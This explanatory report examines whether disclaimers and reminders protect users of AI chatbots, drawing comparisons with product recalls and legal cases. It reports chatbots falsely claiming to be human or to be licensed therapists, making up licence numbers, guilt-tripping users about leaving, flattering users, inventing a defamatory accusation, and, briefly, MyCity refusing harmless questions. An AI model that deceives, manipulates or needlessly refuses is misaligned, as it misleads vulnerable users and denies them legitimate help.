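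One piece of evidence for Bores's view is a trial in which researchers assigned people to talk to Replika or play games for three weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that talking to the chatbot had no overall effect on people's social lives, but those who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more. The researchers did not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, so something else, such as a strong desire for company, may explain part of the link.

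Knowing that a companion isn't human may also not change a more important belief. Laestadius points out that people can know this and still feel that the companion is "a bit sentient". Campos-Castillo describes New York's notice as including a statement that the companion cannot feel human emotion, which would address that belief directly. However, the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human.

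Some users do mistake a chatbot for a person. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) mentions a cognitively impaired man who fell and died on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York City. Even if 98% of users know what they are talking to, a service with a million users could have 20,000 who don't or aren't sure.

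### What trials have measured

No published trial appears to have given regular users of companion chatbots repeated reminders and measured their attachment, distress or time spent chatting. The closest is a small experiment, *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), in which 46 people recruited at places such as fairs, shops and a museum chatted for 15 minutes with a Replika companion named Jackie. Beforehand, half read that Jackie was programmed to simulate social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it", and the others read that its warmth came from a deep mind and emotion.

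People who had read the "mindless" description gave Jackie lower ratings as a companion they could bond with and feel in step with (*p* = 0.04). They did not rate it significantly lower as one that could inspire or improve them (*p* = 0.57). This gives Bores some support, but not much:

- Everyone read one of the two descriptions, so the difference could mean that the "minded" one made Jackie more appealing, and not that the "mindless" one put people off.
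- When participants later chose a phrase to describe Jackie, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The descriptions may barely have registered.
- Only two participants regularly used a companion, and a single description before a first meeting is very different from a notice every three hours in a relationship that has lasted a year.

Banks and Li doubt the value of reminders. Newcomers were already sceptical of Jackie as a companion, so a reminder would have added little. Banks and Li also worry that reminders could harm people who get real support from a chatbot.

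A notice may do more when it contains something the user doesn't know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its influence. Companion users might similarly be told that the company can change the character without warning, or that their confessions lack the legal protection they would have with a therapist. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the first kind of reminder for users who are repeatedly distressed by the relationship.

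Laestadius told Kokal that a proper study would involve people in emotional crisis, which is hard to imitate in a laboratory and hard to get approved by an ethics board. If one user in 1,000 has a suicidal crisis in a given month and reminders raise that rate by a quarter, researchers would also need about 280,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Only the companies have data on that scale, and Laestadius wants them to share it and commit to publishing the results whatever they are.

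Researchers could use differences between the New York and California laws to test the effect of reminders without withholding any that are legally required. New York requires regular reminders for adults, while California does not require them for most adults. If a company gave only the reminders each state requires, researchers could compare how chat time and crisis referrals changed in the two states after New York's law took effect in November 2025. The comparison would not work if the company showed the same notices in both states.

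Such a study would also need a definition of harm. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the research does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. If a reminder made users feel less close to a chatbot, that would not necessarily make them better off.

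### Therapists and doctors on Character.AI and Meta

A false claim to be a therapist is different, because users can't easily tell from the conversation that it is false and may delay getting real treatment. Both the label and the behaviour are also at fault, as they were when Father Justin offered absolution.

Character.AI lets users design characters for others to talk to, and many designed therapists. In October 2024 the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued the company. According to Nguyen and colleagues, she alleges that he became deeply attached to a character, withdrew from life offline and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. Character.AI announced that every chat would carry a revised notice that the character was not a real person, and that users would get an alert after an hour of use. That December it added another notice to characters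 whose names included words such as "therapist" or "doctor", telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. It also introduced a separate model for teenagers, which changed how the chatbot behaved.

The therapist characters went on claiming credentials. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and state officials to investigate Character.AI and Meta, which let people build similar characters on Instagram. The groups alleged that, despite the companies' notices, the characters claimed licences they did not have and promised confidentiality they could not provide. Two months earlier the news site 404 Media had found therapist characters on Instagram that made up licence numbers. Some of Meta's characters later began saying they were not licensed when asked if they were. But a test character the groups built on Meta's platform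 still claimed to be licensed, even though its instructions said it was not.

In August 2025 the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. The larger changes that followed concerned children's access more than chatbots' claims to be therapists. Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, more than a year after the Setzer lawsuit. For adults, the main visible response to the therapist characters was still a notice.

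### When the notice and the chatbot disagree

A platform writes a notice once, for everybody, and the model may never receive it as input. MyCity's chatbot said it could be used for professional advice while the page around it warned against doing so. The mismatch is worse with companion and therapist chatbots, because a user who has doubts is likely to ask the character about them. Unlike the notice, the character can answer in its own voice, refer to the user's life, and answer again if the user is still unsure.

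The reminder is also far outnumbered by the chatbot's other messages. If a companion sends one message a minute, a user who chats for three hours gets about 180 messages and two notices. Reuters reported that the chatbot in the case Luria mentions belonged to Meta, and that its first few messages had pushed the notice about AI-generated text off the screen.

A companion chatbot can undermine a reminder that it is not human without making any false claim about what it is. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) quotes one that told a tired student it wondered whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. Other companions often expressed needs of their own, and users felt obliged to look after them. The reminder does not directly contradict any of these messages, so a user can accept it and still feel guilty about closing the app.

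The conflict between what a chatbot claims and what its user knows may itself cause distress. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, describes a character whose claims to be "real" made one user want them to be true, which made it painful to know they were false. Another reminder would repeat the painful part, while stopping the character from making the claim would address the cause. Laestadius, a critic of reminders, would prohibit any chatbot from lying about its status, which is a stricter rule than the laws' supporters might expect from their critics.

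### Measures that change the conversation

| Measure | Type of response | What it changes for the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not human" reminder | Label | A notice beside the same conversation | Most users already know |
| "Not a professional" notice | Label | A notice beside the same advice | The character can contradict it |
| Crisis referral | Behaviour change | A message about suicide now produces a helpline number | The system can miss a message or misread one |
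| Age or time limit | Restriction | No conversation beyond the limit | The operator has to know the user's age, and users may lose support |
| Block on licence claims | Behaviour change | The character no longer claims a licence | It can go on giving the same advice |

In health care, several states do more than require notices. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a licensed health professional is providing the care. It covers a chatbot's functions as well as its advertising, so an operator can't comply by rewording the web page while the character still calls itself a psychologist. Illinois went further in August 2025 and barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, so a chatbot can't act as a therapist there even if it truthfully says it has no licence.

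The evidence that design affects how people see a chatbot is better than the evidence for reminders. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) compared versions of a chatbot among about 2,400 people. Those who used the version with the most humanlike style rated it 0.39 points more humanlike than those who used the plainest version rated theirs. But they did not rate it as more conscious, and the effects on engagement and trust varied around the world. A plainer style might therefore weaken the impression that Bores worries about without necessarily making users safer.

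Restriction also has some experimental support, though not among companion users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people went back to AI. But 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and people who lose a companion may react very differently. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

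Nguyen and colleagues propose basing the response on the pattern of use instead of elapsed time. In 114 conversations, excluding role-play, they found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%. These signs included letting the AI settle personal judgments and treating it as a substitute for other people. A chatbot could respond to the first by asking for the user's own view before giving advice, and to the second by encouraging other sources of support. Open models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. However, this approach requires an operator to monitor intimate conversations, and a false alarm could disrupt a relationship that was helping someone. The team therefore wants stronger evidence for more intrusive steps, and no drastic step based on an automated detector alone.

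New York's legislature has since moved from requiring notices towards restricting what chatbots say. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, bill S9051B passed both houses and went to the governor. For users under 18, it would bar companions from suggesting that they are human, flattering the user or making emotional appeals. The New York State Senate's text also bars any output that implies a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure, which would cover a therapist character whether or not it mentioned a licence. The bill would also stop companions from asking minors unprompted questions about their emotions. Under the 2025 law, asking such questions helps to classify a chatbot as a companion, which must then give reminders.

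## What do product recalls show about warnings in place of redesign?

Makers of cots, furniture and medical equipment also have to choose between warning about a hazard and removing it. Safety engineers have a standard order of preference: remove the hazard by design, put a guard between people and the hazard if that isn't possible, and warn people about any danger that remains. An operator that responds to a dangerous answer only by adding a disclaimer has skipped the first two steps.

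### Why warnings come last

*Hierarchy of Controls*, workplace guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has five levels. Employers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then replace it with something safer, then use engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation. Administrative controls, such as training and job rotation, come fourth, and protective equipment, such as gloves, comes last. A warning is most like an administrative control because it works by changing what people do.

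The first three levels rank highest because they protect people "without significant human interaction". A barrier protects a tired worker as well as an alert one, but training and gloves work only while people keep making an effort. CDC accepts these weaker controls while better ones are being developed, and CNET used its review notice in the same way.

When a warning requires repeated effort, even a small chance of forgetting adds up. Suppose parents have to fasten a harness every time their baby sleeps, and they remember 99 times out of 100. The chance that they fasten it every time over 90 sleeps is 0.99<sup>90</sup>, or about 40%, so they will probably leave it open at least once. Screwing a chest of drawers to the wall takes effort only once. A disclaimer about checking a chatbot's answers is like the harness, because users have to make the same effort every time.

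Makers of medical devices follow a shorter version of the order, in the international risk-management standard ISO 14971. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body, describes three options:

1. **Safe design.** The maker designs a single-use device so that nobody can use it twice.
2. **Protective measures.** The maker adds a cover, a barrier or an alarm.
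3. **Information for safety.** The maker warns people not to reuse the device, or trains them.

An alarm ranks above a printed warning, presumably because it sounds only when there is danger. By the same logic, a display that reliably flagged doubtful AI answers would rank above a disclaimer that is always shown.

Under ISO 14971, a maker that adds a warning must also verify that it works and check that it creates no new risks. If the remaining risk is still too high and further controls are impracticable, the maker can weigh that risk against the device's benefits. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the maker must change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it. Restricting the intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients, may change only the device's stated purpose. The standard allows this kind of relabelling only near the end of the process.

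The European Union's AI Act requires a similar order for "high-risk" AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". Where appropriate, it must then control the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and sometimes training.

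A provider could argue that stopping a language model from making things up is not "technically feasible", because nobody knows how, and that it can therefore only offer information. But the provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable and evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A notice that a chatbot is not for medical advice would not excuse the provider from considering the people who will predictably ask for it.

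The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and to August 2028 for another, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An avatar like Father Justin would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has taken adequate safety measures. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't include disclaimers.

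### What counts as a recall

The legal meaning of a recall can be much broader than the everyday one, in which a company takes a product back. US medical device rules include relabelling in their definitions of both "correction" and "removal" (eCFR, *§ 806.2 Definitions*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition of a recall, quoted in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025), covers both corrections and removals. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is narrower.

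| Term | Definition | Can a new label be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction (US devices) | "repair, modification, adjustment, relabeling, destruction, or inspection (including patient monitoring)" without moving the device elsewhere | Yes |
| Removal (US devices) | Moving the device elsewhere for the same kinds of work, apart from patient monitoring | Yes, if the maker takes the device away to relabel it |
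| Recall (US devices) | "a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product" that the FDA considers unlawful and would take legal action against | Yes |
| Recall (AI Act) | A measure aimed at "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use", for a system that deployers can already use | No |
| Withdrawal (AI Act) | A measure to keep a system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market" | No |

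An American maker of medical devices can carry out a recall by changing only a label. That is the right remedy if, say, the device works but its instructions give the wrong dose. But the word "recall" alone doesn't show whether a maker has repaired a product, destroyed it or put a new sticker on it. A vehicle recall can be a software update, as Tesla's was in 2023.

A "recall" under the *EU AI Act* is closer to what the earlier cases called withdrawal, such as New York City taking down MyCity. If a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires the provider to bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. A label could presumably bring a system into line if the breach was in the information supplied with it, but not if it was in the design. For general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a provider to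 restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A new stated purpose can also have legal consequences. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" partly by what the provider says in instructions and advertising. An unplanned change to a system after its launch is a "substantial modification" if it alters the purpose the provider had it assessed for. But the definition requires a change to the system, so it is unclear whether a new description alone would qualify.

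### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, in 2009. According to *KID's Statement on the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play Sleeper Recall* (2019), by the campaign group Kids In Danger, the first official warning came in May 2018, when the US regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), warned about deaths in inclined sleep products in general without naming the Rock 'n Play. The CPSC advised parents to use the harness, or to stop using the product once their baby could roll over.

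On 5 April 2019, CPSC (2019) and Fisher-Price issued a warning about the Rock 'n Play. Since 2015, ten babies aged three months or older had died in it after rolling over without the harness fastened. The regulator told parents to stop using the sleeper by the time their baby was three months old, or as soon as the baby showed signs of rolling over. Fisher-Price left out the age limit, which made its advice harder to follow because a baby may roll over for the first time while asleep.

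Three days later, Consumer Reports linked the sleeper to 32 deaths. The American Academy of Pediatrics cited that figure when it called for a recall (Rivas, 2019, *All models of Fisher-Price Rock N' Play sleepers recalled after infant deaths*). On 12 April, one week after the warning, Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers and offered owners a refund or voucher. CPSC's *Fisher-Price Recalls Rock 'n Play Sleepers Due to Reports of Deaths* (2019) put the number of deaths at more than 30.

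The official death count tripled in a week mainly because the two notices counted different deaths. The warning covered deaths since 2015 in which an unrestrained baby had rolled over. The recall went back to 2009 and also included deaths "under other circumstances". A warning can protect people only from the danger it describes, so babies whose parents always fastened the harness may still have been at risk from other dangers.

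By January 2023 the number of reported deaths had reached about 100, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock 'n Play Sleepers* (2023). At least eight of those deaths happened after the original recall. Fisher-Price said it could not confirm the circumstances of some of the reported deaths, or that the product involved was a Rock 'n Play.

If the other 92 or so deaths all happened before the recall, the rate fell from nearly ten a year to about two. Refunds don't explain the whole drop, because shops had also stopped selling the sleeper and babies outgrow it within months. Some later deaths may also have gone unreported. But the eight known deaths after the recall show that a recall has some of the weaknesses of a warning, because owners have to hear about it, believe it and stop using something they already have at home.

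### IKEA's chests of drawers

Some IKEA chests of drawers, including the MALM range, could tip over onto a child if they weren't fixed to the wall. Two toddlers died under MALM chests in 2014. In July 2015, CPSC's *IKEA Offers Free Wall Anchoring Repair Kit for Chests and Dressers* (2015) announced what it called a repair programme. IKEA offered owners a free kit of wall anchors, instructions and warning labels, but kept selling the MALM chests.

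Another toddler died under a MALM chest in February 2016. That June, CPSC's *IKEA Recalls 29 Million MALM and Other Models of Chests and Dressers* (2016) announced a recall because the chests did not meet the industry's voluntary safety standard. CPSC's *IKEA Reannounces Recall of MALM and Other Models of Chests and Dressers* (2017) followed one more death.

| Date | Remedy | Chests covered in the US | Child deaths known, all models |
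|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2015 | Free anchoring kit with warning labels | 27 million | 5 |
| 28 June 2016 | Refund, or a free kit that IKEA would install on request | 29 million | 6, then 7 after the discovery of a 2011 death |
| 21 November 2017 | The same choice, with free collection of returned chests | 17.3 million, after IKEA corrected its figures | 8 |

In the safety hierarchy, a wall anchor is a guard, so the 2015 kit was better than a warning alone. But the kit worked only if owners heard about it, got one and screwed the chest to the wall. The 2016 recall kept the kit and made it easier to use, because IKEA would now install it. For owners who chose the refund, the recall removed the hazard altogether.

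Seven of the eight children died under unanchored chests, and the regulator did not know whether the eighth chest had been anchored. This is weaker evidence for anchors than it sounds, because if owners had anchored 20% of the chests and the anchors did nothing, there would be a 21% chance (0.8<sup>7</sup>) that all seven were unanchored. Simple mechanics is a better reason to think that anchors work.

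Between June 2016 and November 2017, reports of MALM chests tipping over rose from 41 to 186. Publicity about the recall probably led people to report accidents they had previously kept to themselves, since the recall can hardly have made the chests less stable. AI incident counts can rise after bad press for the same reason, even if the operator has just fixed the system.

The two histories show that a warning or an add-on can leave a deadly hazard in people's homes. They don't show how often this happens, because the sample is biased. When a warning works well enough, no later recall draws attention to it.

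### How many people act on a warning or recall

The notices about the sleepers and the chests give the number of products sold and deaths, but not how many parents used the harness, how many owners anchored their chests or how many claimed refunds. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how well the warnings or the recalls worked.

A warning can prevent more injuries than a recall if few owners respond to the recall. Suppose a product injures 100 people a year. If half the owners follow a warning, and following it prevents 60% of their accidents, the warning prevents 30 injuries. If a recall removes the hazard completely but only 20% of owners respond, it prevents 20. However, the recall also stops new sales, which protects everyone who would have bought the product later.

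Software updates can solve most of the problem of getting owners to take part in a recall. Tesla's update reached nearly all the recalled cars, which would be hard to match if every owner had to return a product to a shop.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices that contain AI are a closer comparison, because regulators record their recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls among 950 devices, involving only 60 of them (6.3%). The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, with 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, which suggests that some makers could have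 found the faults before launch.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributes 75% of them to software issues, such as incorrect drug doses and lost scans. The makers may not have repaired the software, since a maker can respond to a software fault by giving users new instructions instead.

Chen and colleagues compared the causes of 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices with the causes of recalls of other devices that the FDA had cleared by the same route. The labelling figures below are totals for the five label-related causes, such as misleading claims and mixed-up labels.

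| Cause of recall | Other devices (43,100 recalls) | Software-related devices (9,639 recalls) | AI-enabled devices (162 recalls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 7% | 32% | 42% |
| Maker still investigating | 9% | 6% | 23% |
| Labelling | 6.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

A faulty label was the recorded cause of only two of the 162 AI recalls, so a new label would have left most of the underlying faults in place. At the rate for software-related devices, there would have been about four such recalls, so the difference between the two groups could be chance.

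How people use a device may matter more than what its label says. Ren, Zheng and colleagues studied 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), 43 of which had been recalled. Of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, meaning that people did not use them as the maker expected, 39% had been recalled, compared with 3.6% of the rest. After adjusting for other factors, the study associated usage problems with about 3.3 times the rate of recall, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7. Better instructions might prevent some of these problems and a design that makes misuse difficult might prevent others, but the study can't show which would work better.

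Recall figures also leave out repairs made without a recall. Lee and colleagues did not count software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls. This might help explain why Ren and colleagues found recalls for only 2% of standalone software products, compared with 12% of products that combined software with hardware. Standalone software may be safer, or it may be easier to fix without announcing a recall.

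### How far the comparison applies to AI

Fisher-Price and IKEA had to rely on notices partly because millions of their products were already in people's homes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can't give that reason, because it can change the model for every user at once. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, users didn't have to claim a refund or fix anything themselves.

Developers of models that anyone can download are in much the same position as Fisher-Price, because they can publish a better version but can't delete the copies on other people's computers. The 2026 EU amendment allows for this by making what counts as a reasonable correction depend partly on how the provider released the system. It gives open-source releases as an example, and suggests that providers who keep control through a website or platform could also monitor misuse.

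A company that hosts an AI system can also remove an old version completely, whereas a recalled infant sleeper may still turn up at a garage sale. But OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o only because it still had the earlier version, and testers need the old version to measure whether a fix worked. A sensible host would therefore withdraw a faulty version from users but keep a copy for testing.

Even hosted software can be slow to fix when safety rules apply. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* explains that European device makers may need to involve an outside assessor before making a change that could affect safety or performance. In the United States, 108 of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues studied were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

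A specific warning can be very useful while a fix is pending. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a hypothetical AI tool that rules out prostate cancer but starts to miss more cases with one scanner setting. The maker sends hospitals a safety notice, and they switch off the rule-out function for that setting and have radiologists check those scans until an update arrives. The notice works because it identifies the inputs on which the tool fails and goes to people who can act on it.

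Faults in AI models are often harder to locate than faults in furniture. An engineer can test whether a chest of drawers tips over and change its weight or shape. GPT-4o's flattery had no single cause, and a developer can't stop a language model from approving of baptism with Gatorade by removing one part. AI-enabled medical devices usually have a much narrower job than a chatbot, but makers were still looking for the cause in 23% of the recalls that Chen and colleagues examined.

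A fix can also cause a new fault. Software changes were the recorded cause of seven of those 162 recalls. *Operational disruption in healthcare associated with software functionality issue* describes a hospital system in which security updates often forced restarts, during which staff could not monitor patients centrally. MyCity's chatbot became more cautious and then refused harmless questions. Physical products have this problem too, which is why ISO 14971 requires makers to check their safety measures for new risks. The risk of new faults is a reason to test a fix before releasing it, and perhaps to switch off the faulty feature in the meantime.

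What users lose when a product is removed also matters. Parents who gave up the Rock 'n Play could use a cot instead. People who lose a chatbot that is right 95% of the time may have no equally convenient replacement, and most of its mistakes will do far less harm than a falling chest of drawers. ISO 14971 lets makers weigh a product's benefits against its remaining risk. For a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong opening hours, a disclaimer may be enough.

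The best argument for relying more on warnings with AI is that its uses are open-ended. The maker of a sleeper, which has one purpose, can list most of the ways it might hurt a baby, but nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose chatbot. Developers can't design out hazards they haven't thought of, so some general warning will always be necessary. But this argument applies only to faults nobody has found yet. After an incident, the operator knows at least one input that produces a harmful answer, and can try to fix that answer before resorting to a warning.

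## Why do organisations choose a label, and when does the law accept it?

An operator that knows which question produced a harmful answer may still prefer a warning to a repair. Staff can write a notice in an afternoon, while a repair takes longer, costs an unknown amount and may fail. Researchers do not appear to have asked operators why they relabelled a system, so the reasons have to be inferred from the costs operators faced and what they said in public.

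### Speed, cost and control

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Talia Ringer, a computer science professor, told the Associated Press that fixing this would probably require retraining the model. Ringer said that for now xAI could only apply "some more Band-Aids, like adding filters on responses and tweaking the prompt" (comment reproduced by the University of Illinois).

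Neither of these Band-Aids is relabelling. Both can change the answers that users get, but neither changes the model itself.

Browning (2026) reports in *Libel by Chatbot?* that Musk first played the episode down, saying that Grok had been "manipulated" and was "too compliant to user prompts". Within days, xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and announced that it had "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse". Refactoring normally means reorganising software code, not retraining a model. If reorganising the code was enough to fix the problem, the repair was quicker than Ringer expected.

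An operator seldom knows at first what kind of fault its system has. It can predict the cost of a notice but not of a repair, so it has a reason to start with the notice, even if the repair later turns out to be easy.

An organisation that deploys another firm's model has less control and may be unable to retrain it, but it can do more than add a disclaimer. New York City ran its MyCity chatbot on Microsoft's service and probably had no way to retrain the model. The city could still change the chatbot's instructions, the web pages it drew on and the topics it accepted, or switch it off, as the city eventually did.

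The choice also depends on who pays for the errors. Suppose a chatbot's wrong refund rule costs 1,000 customers $650 each in a year, and a repair costs $100,000. The repair would save customers $650,000, but if only 2% of them get their money back from the company, it would save the company just $13,000. If a disclaimer defeats those customers' claims too, the company pays them nothing even without the repair.

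Insurance could further weaken the incentive to fix a system. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 the insurance market Lloyd's of London launched cover, sold through the start-up Armilla, for companies sued over underperforming AI products. A company with such a policy has less to gain from a repair, unless the insurer charges more for an unreliable system.

### Protecting a reputation

Customers and journalists can see a new notice, but a company may spend a month on a repair and have nothing to show them. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory deals with this public side of a crisis. As Popchanovska and colleagues summarise it, an organisation chooses its response according to how responsible people think the organisation is. The theory sorts responses into denying, diminishing and rebuilding.

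It does not treat relabelling separately, so the last column below is an inference from how a new label affects the apparent blame.

| Strategy | Usual forms | A relabelling that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Denial, attacking the accuser, scapegoating | A new "not for this purpose" rule that the company uses to blame the user |
| Diminish | Excuses and justifications | A "beta" notice that makes errors seem normal, as with MyCity |
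| Rebuild | Apology and compensation | An honest new label together with a refund, as at Cursor |

Most disclaimers added after an incident probably count as diminishing. The organisation doesn't deny the error, but it suggests that the user had fair warning and shares the blame.

The theory is about reputation, so it can't show whether anyone fixed the system. A company can apologise, pay compensation and still leave the chatbot giving the same answer. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the information that regulators, courts and the public need. A disclaimer might have the same effect if users who expect mistakes stop reporting them.

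### Air Canada's refund rule

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduced rate within the week. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

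In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly given them misleading information, and that they had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

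Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. In crisis communication theory, the airline's argument made a scapegoat of its own software. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

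The decision does not mention any on-screen warning about the chatbot, so it leaves open whether a disclaimer would have helped. Rivers rejected the argument about the linked page, which suggests a disclaimer might also have failed, since both leave the checking to the customer. But Rivers also found that Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the site was accurate. A clear notice that the chatbot could be wrong, and that the fare page was the one to trust, would have given him one.

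Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but it lost this argument because it did not give the tribunal a copy of them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among legal academics, Low (2024) asked what the terms were and whether they would hold up against a consumer. Steve Hedley, who had started the discussion, called the case "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. PYMNTS writes that the case established that companies are liable for their AI systems' statements, which is too strong for a small-claims ruling. Business Law Today advises companies both to warn consumers about a system's limitations and to train it to give accurate results.

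### ChatGPT's false accusation

In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The real case had nothing to do with Walters. When Riehl asked for the full text, ChatGPT invented that too, with a wrong case number. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

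Riehl had seen several warnings. According to an OpenAI court filing published by Law360, a line just below the text box read that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Another warning appeared at login, and the terms of use required users to verify the output before publishing it. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) adds that ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open his link and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. This warning was much more useful than the general ones because it concerned the specific answer he received.

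A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, identifies three separate grounds for the ruling:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, and within 90 minutes he knew that it had done so here.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. An expert whose evidence Walters did not challenge testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce errors.
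- Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

The warnings therefore helped OpenAI, but the judge also gave the company credit for trying to reduce errors. Goldman thinks such a weak case offers only limited guidance, and points out that if disclaimers alone were enough to avoid liability, defamation claims over AI output would be pointless.

Browning, a retired Texas judge, objects to giving disclaimers much weight. He argues that newspapers can be liable for defamation even though readers know the papers make mistakes. AI companies also advertise their models' high scores on the bar exam while warning that the output is unreliable. An ordinary reader also might not know what Riehl knew about the lawsuit.

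### Why the results differ

| | Moffatt | Walters |
|---|---|---|
| Person who sued | The user who received the answer | The person the answer was about |
| Legal claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Defamation |
| Did the reader believe the answer? | Yes, and bought flights because of it | No, after checking |
| Warnings | None mentioned, only a link to the correct rule | Several general ones and one about this lawsuit |
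| Evidence of care to avoid errors | Not enough for the tribunal | Expert evidence that Walters did not challenge |
| Financial loss | C$650.88 | None |

The two results are compatible, because Moffatt reasonably believed the answer he got and lost money as a result, whereas Riehl doubted the answer he got and Walters lost nothing. Even without a disclaimer, Walters would have had trouble proving fault or damage. If Riehl had published the accusation and advertisers had dropped Walters's show, the warnings would have been much weaker evidence that readers knew not to believe it.

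The Georgia judge also assumed that a reasonable user who had received repeated disclaimers would try to verify the answer. That is a legal standard, not a finding about how most people behave. The two experiments on a similar ChatGPT notice found no clear effect on what people believed or decided, so a court that treats such a notice as protection may overestimate its effect.

### Decisions in 2026

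Google relied on the Walters ruling when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware. He alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes in 22 outputs between August and October 2025. Google argued that, because of its warnings, no reasonable person would have relied on the outputs.

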